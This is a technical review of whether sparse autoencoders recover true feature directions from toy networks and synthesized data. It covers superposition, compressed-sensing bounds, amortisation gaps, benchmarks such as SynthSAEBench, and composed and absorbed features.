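The closed-form theorem is correct for a single antipodal pair, because the true directions reconstruct every input exactly at any sparsity, but it fails for the triangle. The theorem allows spare latents. With four latents, an autoencoder can use the directions right, left, up and down, which reconstruct every point in the plane. The true directions leave an error of 0.03 on the input above, so they do not minimise the loss.

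A problem remains even without spare latents. With exactly three latents, making each one slightly longer reduces the error on inputs that activate two of them and has almost no effect on inputs with one active feature. The proof by Cui and colleagues covers pairs, triangles and their counterparts in more dimensions, such as tetrahedra, but not larger polygons. It checks only that the errors average to zero over inputs, which can happen while the squared error is still above its minimum.

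The uniqueness theorem fails for two antipodal pairs at right angles, one of the most common toy geometries. Suppose the four features point right, left, up and down, and four latents point along the diagonals between them. The feature pointing right activates the two nearest latents at 0.71 times its value, and their contributions add up to the original vector. These latents reconstruct every activation without error, although each has a cosine of only 0.71 with the nearest feature directions. Cui and colleagues work out uniqueness in detail only for two features at right angles in two dimensions, where there is no superposition.

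An L1 penalty would favor the true directions in this case, because they need a total activation of only 1 for a feature of value 1, while the turned latents need 1.41. TopK with k = 1 would also rule out the turned latents, because they have to fire in pairs. Sparse inputs therefore make the true directions one of the best solutions, but a limit on the autoencoder's activity is also needed to favor them over the turned latents. Bal's TopK results fit this, since recovery was perfect with four active latents and less reliable with more.

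*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes earlier theory as limited to tied weights and proposes a framework that also covers other kinds of sparse dictionary.

### Do the toy experiments support the theory?

Cui and colleagues tested their theory on toy networks with 200 features and 20 hidden dimensions, using ReLU autoencoders with 200 latents. They presented each feature alone, summed each latent's activations over many samples, and counted the latent as responding to that feature if the sum exceeded a threshold. The average number of features each latent responded to fell clearly as S rose, which they take as support for the theory.

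The measurement could produce such a decline by itself. At S = 0.99, a feature is nonzero in one-fiftieth as many samples as at S = 0.5, so its total activation is about 50 times smaller even if the autoencoder is the same. Fewer features would therefore pass the threshold at high sparsity, unless Cui and colleagues adjusted it for this. Presenting features one at a time also leaves out the combinations that cause shrinking and vanishing. With a packing ratio of 10, the optimality and uniqueness theorems don't apply to the experiment unless the network dropped at least 160 of its features.

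They also tried a remedy that weights the reconstruction error in each hidden dimension by how much that dimension varies. At low S, the weighted autoencoder recovered the feature values more accurately than the ordinary one, with a similar reconstruction error. On the language model Pythia-160M, the weighting raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average.

The weighting cannot help recover an antipodal pair, because the true directions already give zero error, which stays zero under any weight. The weights also depend on the orientation of the hidden layer, since rotating the whole layer changes the variance along each hidden dimension but not the toy network's outputs. The benefit in toy networks may therefore depend on the orientation that training happened to produce.

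### How many dimensions would an ideal solver need?

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gives a benchmark for how much a hidden layer can preserve. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) explains that a solver can recover k active features out of n if m is at least of order k ln(n/k). The solver must know W, and W must not map two different sparse inputs to the same activation. Random directions usually satisfy this second condition.

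In experiments with random directions, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that a constant of about 2 fits the results, so that m should be at least 2k ln(n/k). If we replace k with the average number of active features, n(1 − S), the number of features cancels out. What remains is an upper limit on the packing ratio that depends only on sparsity:

n/m ≤ 1 / [2(1 − S) ln(1/(1 − S))]

| Sparsity S | Largest packing ratio |
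|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 10.9 |
| 0.999 | 72 |

Bal's network stores 22 features in 8 dimensions at S = 0.95, a ratio of 2.75, which is within the limit on average. However, about 30% of inputs contain two or more stored features, and for k = 2 the yardstick gives 9.6 dimensions, more than the network's 8. The network used by Cui and colleagues has a packing ratio of 10, so it is within the limit only when S is close to 0.99 or higher. If it stored all 200 features at S = 0.9, it would need about 92 dimensions, but it has only 20.

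Longon and colleagues trained 64-feature networks with S = 0.9, and only those with 32 neurons are within the limit. Latents from separately trained networks also matched best at that size. The comparison is rough because their smaller networks dropped features and all their networks applied a ReLU to the hidden layer.

Trained toy networks can also violate the condition on W, because the two features in an antipodal pair cancel when both are active. Some inputs with two active features therefore can't be recovered, however many dimensions the layer has. The yardstick indicates how much a layer of a given size could preserve if its directions were well spread, and a network with many antipodal pairs preserves less.

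### What a single encoder pass loses

Amortised inference uses one fixed encoder for every input. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by doing this instead of running an iterative solver on each input separately.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that the gap cannot be zero when two or more features can be active in any combination and m is smaller than n. Suppose a linear encoder followed by a ReLU recovers the features of every such input exactly. When only feature 2 is active, latent 1 must be zero or negative before the ReLU. When features 1 and 2 are both active, latent 1 must equal feature 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to it. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so each latent could respond only to its own feature. The rank limit on encoder directions makes this impossible when m is smaller than n.

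In the triangle, the encoder vector for feature 1 would need a dot product of 1 with its own column and 0 with the other two. This is impossible because the three columns sum to zero, so their dot products with any vector must also sum to zero. A solver can still recover any input with two active features in this network, because it can treat each combination of active features differently.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that their worst-case result rules out an encoder that perfectly recovers every possible combination of features, but does not rule out one that recovers most ordinary inputs well. Earlier theorems show that an encoder can recover typical inputs well if the inputs follow a suitable random distribution and the encoder starts near the true directions.

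Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, estimate that the number of dimensions a linear readout needs grows roughly with the square of k, the number of active features, whereas the number a nonlinear solver needs grows only in proportion to k. Adding a bias and a nonlinear activation to the readout does not help much, which matters because a ReLU autoencoder's encoder has this form. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active. A solver would need about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. The solver's figure assumes a constant of 1, and with a constant of 2 it would be about 1,840.

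O'Neill and colleagues compared encoding methods on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and exactly 3 active features per input. They scored each method by pairing latents with features and averaging the absolute correlations between their values. When the methods were given the true feature directions, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary encoder, and sparse coding, which optimises the activations for each input, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest on feature values.

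Part of sparse coding's advantage may come from how it handles negative feature values rather than from amortisation. The feature values came from a normal distribution, so half of the active ones were negative. If the autoencoder used a ReLU, as in the proof, a latent that matched the positive values perfectly would still have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its feature. Sparse coding can produce negative values, so it doesn't have this limit. The comparison between the two encoders is fairer, provided both end in the same nonlinearity. In a larger experiment with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, encoders with a hidden layer again did better, by a slightly larger margin.

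### Are the learned directions a bigger problem?

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* avoids the difficulty with signs by using values between 0 and 1. It compares autoencoders with the iterative solver FISTA on data made from random directions. Given the true directions, FISTA reached near-perfect recovery once m passed the yardstick. The autoencoders improved as m grew but levelled off at average correlations of 0.2 to 0.5.

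The researchers then kept the decoder directions the autoencoders had learned and replaced the encoders with FISTA. The scores hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4. An algorithm that used FISTA to learn its own directions reached about 0.75 to 0.95. So for most of these autoencoders, the larger problem was that the decoder directions were wrong, and a better encoder could not make up for that.

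With 100 features, TopK was an exception. Its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true feature directions, and 90% of them were close matches, but only about half of the latents that fired corresponded to features that were present. This is another case where the decoder directions were good but the firing was unreliable, and it occurred without antipodal pairs.

These results may be worse than Bal's partly because features never occur alone. In the experiment with 100 features, every input contains exactly ten active features, so no hidden activation lies along a single column. In Bal's network, more than half of the non-empty inputs contain one stored feature, which gives the autoencoder direct examples of the columns. A larger network with the same S and packing ratio (n/m) has more active features per input and therefore fewer of these examples, so success in a small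 toy network may not carry over to it.

At 5,000 features, neither the autoencoders nor the FISTA-based algorithm found the right directions, and cosines were only about 0.2 to 0.35. The packing ratio had also risen from about 2 to 40, because the experiments set m close to the yardstick, which gives about 46 dimensions for 100 features and 124 for 5,000.

The amount of data per feature also fell. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training samples with ten active features each, so each of 100 features appeared about 500 times, but each of 5,000 features appeared only about ten times. This shortage may partly explain the failure at large scale. In a test with 100 features, the FISTA-based algorithm's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the TopK and ReLU autoencoders stayed around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000. Repeating that test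 with 5,000 features would show whether the failure came from too little data or from how densely the features were packed.

If the encoder is the limiting factor, a compromise between using one shared encoder and optimising separately for each input could help. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al., 2026) proposes one that groups related latents by the angles between them. It would help less if the decoder directions were wrong.

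### Can an autoencoder measure the amount of superposition?

An autoencoder might give a useful estimate of how many features a layer stores even when it can't recover each one accurately. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues estimated this number from each latent's share of total activation, and their estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values across 100 toy networks. Every network had 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, a packing ratio of 4, and only the input sparsity, S, varied. A network should store about 5 features when its inputs are dense and more when they are sparse, so the ratio of effective features to dimensions can rise from about 1 towards 4.

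A simpler measure, based on the sum of the squared weights, worked for the toy networks but failed for the autoencoders. For the autoencoders, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the reference values were between 1 and 4.

Bereska and colleagues then varied the L1 penalty from 0.001 to 10, the number of inputs from 8 to 32, and the number of latents from 2 to 32 times the number of hidden dimensions. Most settings gave stable results. Agreement weakened with very strong penalties, with dictionaries that were very large or too small to hold all the features, and with toy networks whose size made them hard to train. In a separate test on a small network trained on parity problems, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was at least 0.1, but kept growing at 0.01. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of relying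 on absolute counts.

Each autoencoder trained on 10,000 activations, which is a further weakness for the sparsest networks. At S = 0.999, each feature appears about ten times in such a sample, and 98% of the activations come from empty inputs. Errors at this sparsity might have little effect on a correlation across the whole range of sparsities, but they would matter to anyone studying very sparse features.

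The estimated number of features can also be correct when the latents' directions are wrong. If four equally common and equally strong features point right, left, up and down, latents along those directions each have a quarter of the total activation, so the estimate is exactly 4. Latents turned by 45 degrees also have a quarter each, so the estimate is still 4, although none of them matches a feature.

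## How does recovery compare with recovery from synthesized data?

Sparse autoencoders can recover nearly every feature from both trained toy networks and synthesized data, but their scores on synthesized data range from almost zero to almost 100%. The tests differ too much in how many features are active at once, and in how researchers score a match, to show whether directions learned by a network are easier to recover than those chosen for synthesized data.

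In synthesized data, the experimenter chooses the matrix W instead of training a network to find it, but the activations still have the form h = Wx with a sparse x. The autoencoder receives only h, so what it learns can depend only on W and the statistics of x. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't affect recovery, because the autoencoder can rotate its weights to match and reach the same loss. Recovery can therefore depend only on the lengths of W's columns, the angles between them, and how often, how strongly and in what combinations the features occur.

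### What does training change in W?

Experimenters usually give the features in synthesized data random directions of length one. In m dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√m in size and is positive as often as negative. Each feature's squared cosines with the others sum to (n − 1)/m on average, while the lowest possible average is n/m − 1. The difference is 1 − 1/m, however many features there are. Training could therefore halve the sum for 512 features in 256 dimensions, but reduce it by only 3% for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

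Training also changes how the overlap is distributed. Small networks often concentrate it. For instance, the six features that Elhage and colleagues stored in three dimensions can end up at the corners of an octahedron, where each overlaps only with the one opposite it. Other networks spread the overlap more evenly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that overlaps between strongly represented features varied less than overlaps between random vectors, except in some networks where feature frequencies fell off steeply.

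Columns are spread most evenly in an equiangular tight frame, where every pair has the same absolute overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses a frame with 50 columns in 25 dimensions as an illustration. Every absolute overlap in such a frame is 1/7, or about 0.14. Among 50 random directions in the same space, a typical absolute overlap would be about 0.2 and the largest about 0.6.

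The overlaps between features also differ in sign. A ReLU readout removes negative interference, so the largest overlaps in small trained networks are negative. Random directions are as likely to overlap positively as negatively, and some features end up close together by chance. If five features had random directions in a plane, almost half of them would have another feature within 26 degrees, and a latent lying exactly on one would also match the other with a cosine of at least 0.90. In a trained pentagon, the nearest neighbour is always 72 degrees away.

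Finally, a trained W depends on the distribution of x. Training gives important features longer columns and drops features that would add more error through interference than they would remove. In synthesized data, even the rarest feature usually has a column of full length.

These differences may have little effect on the toy network's own loss. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares fixed random projections with trained ones in networks that compress 1,024 features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. The loss fell at the same rate with both, and training the projections lowered it by about a tenth. Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix by hand that reaches the lower bound on interference. Its loss matched that of their trained networks, even though its entries looked nothing like theirs. But a toy network's readout is trained together with W, whereas a sparse autoencoder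 has to find the columns from the activations alone. Two matrices could therefore give the network the same loss and still differ in how easy their columns are to find.

### An early test with 512 random directions

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) published an early test of sparse autoencoders on synthesized data. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the true features and activated about five per input, with values between 0 and 1. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder had a ReLU encoder, decoder directions of length one, an L1 penalty and, in the main runs, 512 latents. They scored it by finding each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction, then averaging over the features.

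With a suitable penalty, the average came close to 1. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well without finding the true directions. That did happen when the penalty was too low, much as it did later with Bal's toy-network autoencoders. Suitable penalties covered a factor of ten, from about λ = 0.015 to 0.15 in the notation |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_j.

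Recovery also stayed nearly complete with up to eight times as many latents as features, although it declined slowly. Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalty coefficients, partly because the Conjecture team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, which Sharkey later called a mistake. The same coefficient therefore gave a larger dictionary a weaker penalty. With eight times as many latents as features, the coefficient they used corresponds to only λ = 0.006. At comparable penalties, and with nearly six latents per stored feature, Bal's L1 autoencoders recovered less than a quarter of the features.

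The number of dimensions may explain this difference. An autoencoder can reconstruct any activation exactly with two opposite latents on each of m perpendicular axes, whatever the true features are. If these axes have random orientations, reconstructing a single feature of value 1 takes a total activation of about 12.8 in 256 dimensions, but only about 2.3 in eight. A latent on the feature's own column takes 1 in either case. A weak penalty can therefore be enough to rule out the dictionary of perpendicular axes in a large space but not in a small one.

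### Would a trained network have given a different result?

In a comment on the Conjecture post, Ryan Greenblatt asked why the team hadn't trained a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues and extracted the features from its hidden layer, which seemed more realistic. Sharkey replied that the polygons and solids in trained toy networks are roughly sets of points as far apart as possible on a sphere, and that random points in 256 dimensions are spread about as well, without having to train another large matrix. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, expected a network with only twice as many features as dimensions to learn mostly antipodal pairs. Sharkey later became less confident in the random directions and wrote that they might lose some "naturalness", though it was unclear whether this mattered for the experiment.

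Random directions in 256 dimensions are indeed far apart, but they differ a good deal from the pairs that Lieberum expected:

| 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five active | Random directions | Antipodal pairs at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with each of the other 511 features | About 0.06 in size | −1 with the partner, 0 with the rest |
| Total squared overlap per feature | 2.0 | 1.0 |
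| Effect of other features on a tied latent's reading | About 0.08 up or down on a typical input | None unless the partner is active, on about 1% of inputs |
| Can latents along the true directions reconstruct every input exactly, with tied weights and no bias? | No | Yes |

The pairs should be easier for an autoencoder than random directions, because its latents need no threshold to ignore absent features and the true directions reconstruct the data perfectly. With random directions, the true dictionary reconstructs the data less accurately than latents on perpendicular axes would, so the autoencoder finds it only because of the sparsity penalty. If a trained network would have learned pairs, then the autoencoder passed a harder test on the Conjecture data than the one Greenblatt proposed.

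A network of this size might not learn pairs. Cowsik and colleagues studied a trained network with 512 features whose overlaps looked like noise, and a hidden layer like that would resemble the synthesized data much more closely.

### Random and learned projections in one study

Liu and colleagues used both kinds of W, though they wanted to know how to tell whether two networks represent the same features. Their random projections had normally distributed entries. For the learned ones, they trained a network with 1,024 features to compress x and recover it:

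x' = TopK(EWx)

Here E is a separate readout matrix, and k equals the true number of active features, either 32 or 64. This network is called a supervised autoencoder because it sees the true features during training. It serves as the toy network, with a TopK readout instead of a ReLU. TopK can discard small positive errors as well as negative ones, so negative overlaps have less advantage over positive ones than they do with a ReLU.

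Liu and colleagues then trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the hidden activations alone, each with 1,024 latents and the correct k. To compare two networks, they measured how well a linear regression could predict one network's values from the other's. With independent random projections, regression on the raw activations should explain about m/n of the variance, or 11% at 111 dimensions, even though both networks store the same features.

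The autoencoders' latents scored well above the raw activations. When the hidden layer had at least k ln(n/k) dimensions (the compressed-sensing estimate without its constant factor), the latents' score approached that of the supervised readouts, which was near perfect. With fewer dimensions, all the scores fell.

So unsupervised autoencoders can extract information about the features that no linear function of the activations contains. But a regression can combine many latents to predict one value, so a high score doesn't require one latent per feature. Liu and colleagues don't report separate recovery scores for random and learned projections or compare decoder directions with the columns of W. Their experiment nearly compares the two kinds of data, and the missing scores could be computed from the same trained autoencoders.

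### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and activated each feature independently, with about 20 active per input. They used so many features per dimension because earlier synthetic tests had typically used about two, which makes recovery easier.

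The four kinds of autoencoder were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Each had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, and both numbers were correct. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each input. Matryoshka autoencoders also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves.

| Feature frequencies | TopK | The other three |
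|---|---|---|
| All equal | 99.9% recovered | Almost none recovered |
| From about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16 | 43% recovered | 7–9% recovered |

With equal frequencies, the three failing autoencoders still explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for every input leaves training less room to find other solutions. TopK was also the exception with 100 features in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, another test on random directions. The directions must have been possible to find despite the failures, since TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they distribute the same number of active latents across inputs.

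Even the TopK autoencoder's success probably covers only the feature directions. If a TopK autoencoder used the true columns as both its encoder and decoder directions, the other active features would still shift each latent's reading by about 0.48 up or down, while a feature's own value is usually near 1. Because 3,180 features are absent and only 20 latents are selected, only about a third of the selected latents would belong to features that were present. Untying the weights would hardly help, because it can lower the total squared interference by only about 3% here. Korznikov and colleagues score the decoder directions and not when the latents fire, so an autoencoder could score 99.9% even if its latents fired mostly when their features were absent.

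In the test with unequal frequencies, all four autoencoders found mainly the most frequent features. Counting every feature equally makes recovery look worse than it is. If the features that TopK recovered were exactly the most frequent 43%, they would account for almost 99% of all feature activations. The most frequent 7–9% would account for 50–60%.

A trained toy network might not have stored the rarest features. Dropping a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs adds almost nothing to the network's loss. An experimenter would then leave that feature out when scoring the autoencoder, as with the ten dropped features in Bal's network. In the synthesized data, the feature has a full-length column, so missing it counts as a failure. Some of the poor recovery may therefore come from scoring the autoencoder on features that a network trained on the same inputs would have discarded.

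### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* is larger still, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active per input. The features are correlated, and many can occur only when a more general feature is present. The benchmark starts with random directions and adjusts them to reduce the sum of their squared overlaps. A tight frame minimises this sum, so the adjustment moves W towards the kind of arrangement that some toy networks learn.

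In practice, the benchmark tests recovery of random directions, because W can't move far from them. At this packing ratio, even the best arrangement has only 5% less total squared overlap than random directions. A feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15, the same as for purely random directions.

The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features can have a latent of their own. It was made this small because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. The benchmark scores each latent by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best type of autoencoder, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88.

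Logistic regression probes, which learn from labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear readout of the hidden layer with a threshold can therefore detect these features well despite the interference, so random overlaps alone don't explain the autoencoders' lower scores. The shortage of latents and the relationships between features are more likely causes.

Another experiment varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and left the feature statistics unchanged. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. Most autoencoders explained less of the variance with fewer dimensions, but matching pursuit autoencoders explained more. Matching pursuit autoencoders select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before selecting the next. As their reconstruction improved, their directions and detection of features got worse. With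 larger overlaps, a flexible encoder can apparently find more combinations of wrong latents that happen to fit an activation.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four autoencoders on this benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK had the best average cosine, 0.64 with k = 20 and 0.83 with k = 100. The other three scored between 0.31 and 0.50, with Matryoshka the worst at both settings. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own test, so different training may explain the disagreement. TopK's directions also improved when k rose to 100, about three times the true number of active features, whereas in Bal's original runs recovery fell as k rose.

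### Why can't the scores be compared directly?

The tests differ in how many dimensions the hidden layer has relative to the yardstick k ln(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. The table compares the two. Its last column gives the average best cosine between a feature and a dictionary of random latents, calculated for each test's number of dimensions, number of latents and treatment of signs.

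| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active per input | k ln(n/k) | Latents | Best cosine with random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 23.1 | 512 | 0.19 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210.0 | 4,096 | 0.14 |
| Bal's trained network | 22 stored | 8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 128 | 0.83 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101.5 | 3,200 | 0.35 |

Bal's perfect TopK score and the almost complete failure of BatchTopK on the synthesized data of Korznikov and colleagues may differ because of the number of dimensions available, rather than because learned directions are easier to recover. Bal's trained network has 8 dimensions and needs about 3, while the synthesized data have 100 and need about 101. Recovery was nearly complete on the Conjecture data, which have random directions and eleven times as many dimensions as they need.

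The exact amount of room is uncertain because the yardstick leaves out a constant whose value, Liu and colleagues note, isn't known in general. A value of about 2 fits the results in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Using it halves every layer's room relative to what that layer needs, but doesn't change the order of the layers.

Room alone doesn't determine recovery. *SynthSAEBench* has more room than Bal's network, but its autoencoders still fall short, and TopK found nearly all the directions in the case with the least room of the four. The yardstick measures whether a solver that already knows the directions can recover the feature values, whereas these tests mostly measure recovery of the directions.

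The tests also differ in how often a feature occurs alone. In Bal's network, 37% of inputs contain exactly one stored feature. The Conjecture data has five active features per input on average, so the share would be about 3% if the features were independent. In the equal-frequency test by Korznikov and colleagues, the share is less than one in 20 million, yet TopK still found the directions. Inputs with a single active feature are therefore not necessary for recovery, though they probably make it easier. They also make it easier to explain, because the theory for very sparse features relies on them.

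Recovery also depends on how much the values of active features vary. In toy models, these values are usually drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is 58% of their mean. In *SynthSAEBench* it is typically about 12%. *SynthSAEBench* reports that increasing this spread improved the decoder directions but made the latents worse at detecting features. It explains that more variable features have more noticeable directions, but their weak activations are hard to tell from interference. By the same reasoning, the usual toy inputs should favour good decoder directions but unreliable detection, whether W is learned or random.

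Chance levels differ just as widely, as the last column of the table shows. An average of 0.8 would be impressive for the Conjecture data but slightly worse than chance in Bal's setting. A fair comparison needs the same number of dimensions and latents.

### How could an experiment isolate the learned directions?

A controlled experiment would change only the angles between the columns of W. It could start from Bal's trained network and generate one set of inputs x. The experimenter would compute h = Wx twice, first with the learned W and then with each column turned to a random direction. The columns would keep their lengths, so the ten dropped features would stay close to zero. The experimenter would then train two copies of the same autoencoder, one on each set of activations, with the same starting weights and training steps. No published study appears to have done this.

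Two versions of W would not be enough. With 22 columns of length one in eight dimensions, random directions have 50% more total squared overlap than the best arrangement. If recovery were worse with random directions, the cause could be the larger total or the loss of the pairs and polygons. A few more versions would separate these explanations:

| Version of W | What it keeps from the learned W | What a change in recovery would indicate |
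|---|---|---|
| Learned, then rotated as a whole | All lengths and angles | Variation between training runs |
| Random directions | Lengths | An effect of the learned angles as a whole |
| Random directions, adjusted to match the total overlap | Lengths and total squared overlap | An effect of how the overlap is distributed |
| Learned, with some columns reversed | Lengths and the size of every overlap | An effect of the signs of the overlaps |

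Reversing the sign of one column in an antipodal pair makes both features point the same way, so no autoencoder can separate them. The test would be more informative in a network without pairs, such as Bal's diffuse network with 160 features in 20 dimensions. Random directions there have only about 14% more total squared overlap than the minimum, so total overlap matters less.

The experiment would need many random draws, because results in a small space could vary a lot from one draw to the next. Among 22 random directions in eight dimensions, the closest two typically have a cosine of about 0.8, and an autoencoder might merge them into one latent. The experiment should also use signed cosines and measure whether each matched latent fires when its feature is active. Antipodal pairs occur mainly in the learned version, so unsigned matching would pair some features in that version with latents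 that don't fire for them. This would rarely happen in the random version.

Existing theory gives little guidance about the result. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* bounds the reconstruction error of the true directions by a multiple of ε², where ε is the largest absolute overlap between two columns. The bound does not depend on where W came from or on the sign of the overlap. For antipodal pairs, ε is 1, the worst possible value, although tied latents reconstruct every input exactly when the pairs are at right angles to each other. For 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, ε is only about 0.3, but tied latents make errors on most inputs. Ranking the two cases by ε alone would therefore make the random directions look easier, which is the opposite of what the direct calculation gives.

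## What happens when features occur together?

When features regularly occur together, a sparse autoencoder often learns combinations of them instead of the individual features. In some cases the combinations have lower loss, so better training would not help. In others, training fails to find the true features even though they have lower loss.

### Two pairs of features in a plane

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest case, a trained toy network, in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They wanted to test Demian Till's suggestion that the L1 penalty encourages an autoencoder to use a single latent for a common combination of features.

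The network has four features and two hidden dimensions. The features form two sets, {x_1, x_2} and {y_1, y_2}. Every input contains exactly one feature from each set, just as a drawn figure has one shape and one colour. All four pairs are equally common, so each feature is active on half of the inputs.

The network stores x_1 and x_2 as one antipodal pair, and y_1 and y_2 as another at right angles to it. This surprised Anders and colleagues, because networks with independent features use superposition only when the inputs are much sparser. But two features from the same set never occur together here, so they never cancel. If the columns have length one, the hidden activation is

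h = (x_1 − x_2, y_1 − y_2)

In the first runs, the two active features always had the same value, drawn between 0 and 1. Anders and colleagues trained five autoencoders with the same settings. All five had latents pointing between a feature from one set and a feature from the other, and only one had any latent along a true feature.

In the next runs, the two values were independent, and the autoencoders learned the diagonals more cleanly at nearly every combination of five learning rates (from 0.00003 to 0.003) and five penalties (λ from 0.01 to 1). Some copies with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found true features, but other copies with the same settings reached a lower loss with diagonal latents.

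In the final experiment, 75% of the inputs contained a single feature and the other 25% contained a pair with independent values. More of the autoencoders found the true features than before, but still not reliably, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty predicted which ones would.

Anders and colleagues also tried a remedy that Till had proposed, an extra loss term for overlap between decoder directions, but it didn't help. The four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four true directions, so a term based on signed cosines has the same value for both sets. A term based on absolute cosines sometimes made two latents collapse onto one direction, and they couldn't separate because moving apart would first increase the term. When a latent coincides with one other and is at right angles to the remaining two, its absolute cosines add up to 1, but halfway to an unused direction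 they add up to 2.1.

The design is a special case because it has as many pairs as features. With ten features in each set, there would be 100 pairs but only 20 features, so an autoencoder with 20 latents couldn't give every pair its own latent. Anders and colleagues expected the autoencoder to learn the true features then, instead of the pairs. The Conjecture test is consistent with this, since its autoencoder found nearly all of the 512 features even though some of them tended to occur together.

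### Did the autoencoders find the wrong features?

Some readers of the post thought the autoencoders had worked correctly. One commenter pointed out that an autoencoder receives only the hidden activations, which contain no trace of the directions the experimenters started from. Another commenter, Lawrence, argued that the diagonals describe the activations better. When both active features have the value a, every activation lies on a diagonal. A single latent along that diagonal reconstructs the activation with a strength of 1.41a, while latents along the two true features need a total strength of 2a.

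The same calculation applies to the other runs. When the two values are independent, the activations fill a square evenly. Reconstructing the point (x, y) requires a total activation of |x| + |y| with latents along the true features, and 1.41 times the larger of |x| and |y| with latents along the diagonals. When only one feature is active, with value a, these totals are a and 1.41a. The table gives the average total activation for exact reconstruction with four latents.

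| Inputs | Latents along the true features | Latents along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal values | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always a pair, independent values | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent values | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The penalty favours the diagonals when every input is a pair, so Lawrence's conclusion holds for the first two sets of runs. One of Lawrence's reasons was that the diagonals are the principal components of the data, but in both cases the activations vary equally in every direction, so no principal component stands out. The conclusion still follows from the argument about total activation, which doesn't depend on principal components.

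By this calculation, the true directions have the lower L1 penalty once about 22% of the inputs contain a single feature, and in these runs 75% did. Anders and colleagues attribute the composed features here to the L1 penalty too, but the penalty favored the true directions, so training more likely got stuck. Till noticed something similar in the first runs, where few of the autoencoders came close to the exact diagonals, even though these have the lowest loss. Till suspected that an autoencoder has few ways to escape a poor solution in such a small space.

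Anders accepted much of the criticism. For the runs with equal values, Anders agreed that the features in the data were not the ones the post had claimed, so the autoencoders weren't really learning composed features. For the runs with independent values, Anders had been surprised by the result but now understood it. Anders had also come to doubt that two sets of mutually exclusive features were a good way to study the problem. But Anders did not concede that the choice of directions is unimportant. If an autoencoder for a language model learned separate latents for the word "the" in three different contexts, it might be impossible to recover a general feature for "the" from them.

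So the experimenter's choice alone doesn't make the network's inputs the true features. In the runs with equal values, four mutually exclusive features on the diagonals could produce exactly the same activations, and no one could tell from the activations which description the experimenter had in mind. With independent values, the first commenter's claim is too strong. The activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original lines, and positions along those two lines are statistically independent. Independent component analysis, a method that searches for independent coordinates, could in principle find the lines. An L1 penalty instead favors low total activation, which here leads to the diagonals.

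A better reason to prefer the toy network's inputs is that its output stage reads each feature separately along that feature's column, so the network has to keep the features apart. An autoencoder trained only on h has no information about the output stage. If its latents differ from the columns, they may describe the activations badly, or describe them well in terms that the network doesn't use.

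### A feature that never occurs alone

The pairs in that network were symmetric, since each feature occurred equally often with either feature of the other set. Many concepts are nested instead. For example, every labrador is a dog, but not every dog is a labrador. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for when latents for specific features activate in place of a general latent in language models.

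Chanin reproduced the effect in toy experiments in 2024, and *Broken Latents* later extended them. These experiments use synthesized data instead of a trained toy network, so they test what an autoencoder does with nested features but not how a network would store them. A network might store them differently, since the one that Anders and colleagues trained arranged its columns according to which features occur together.

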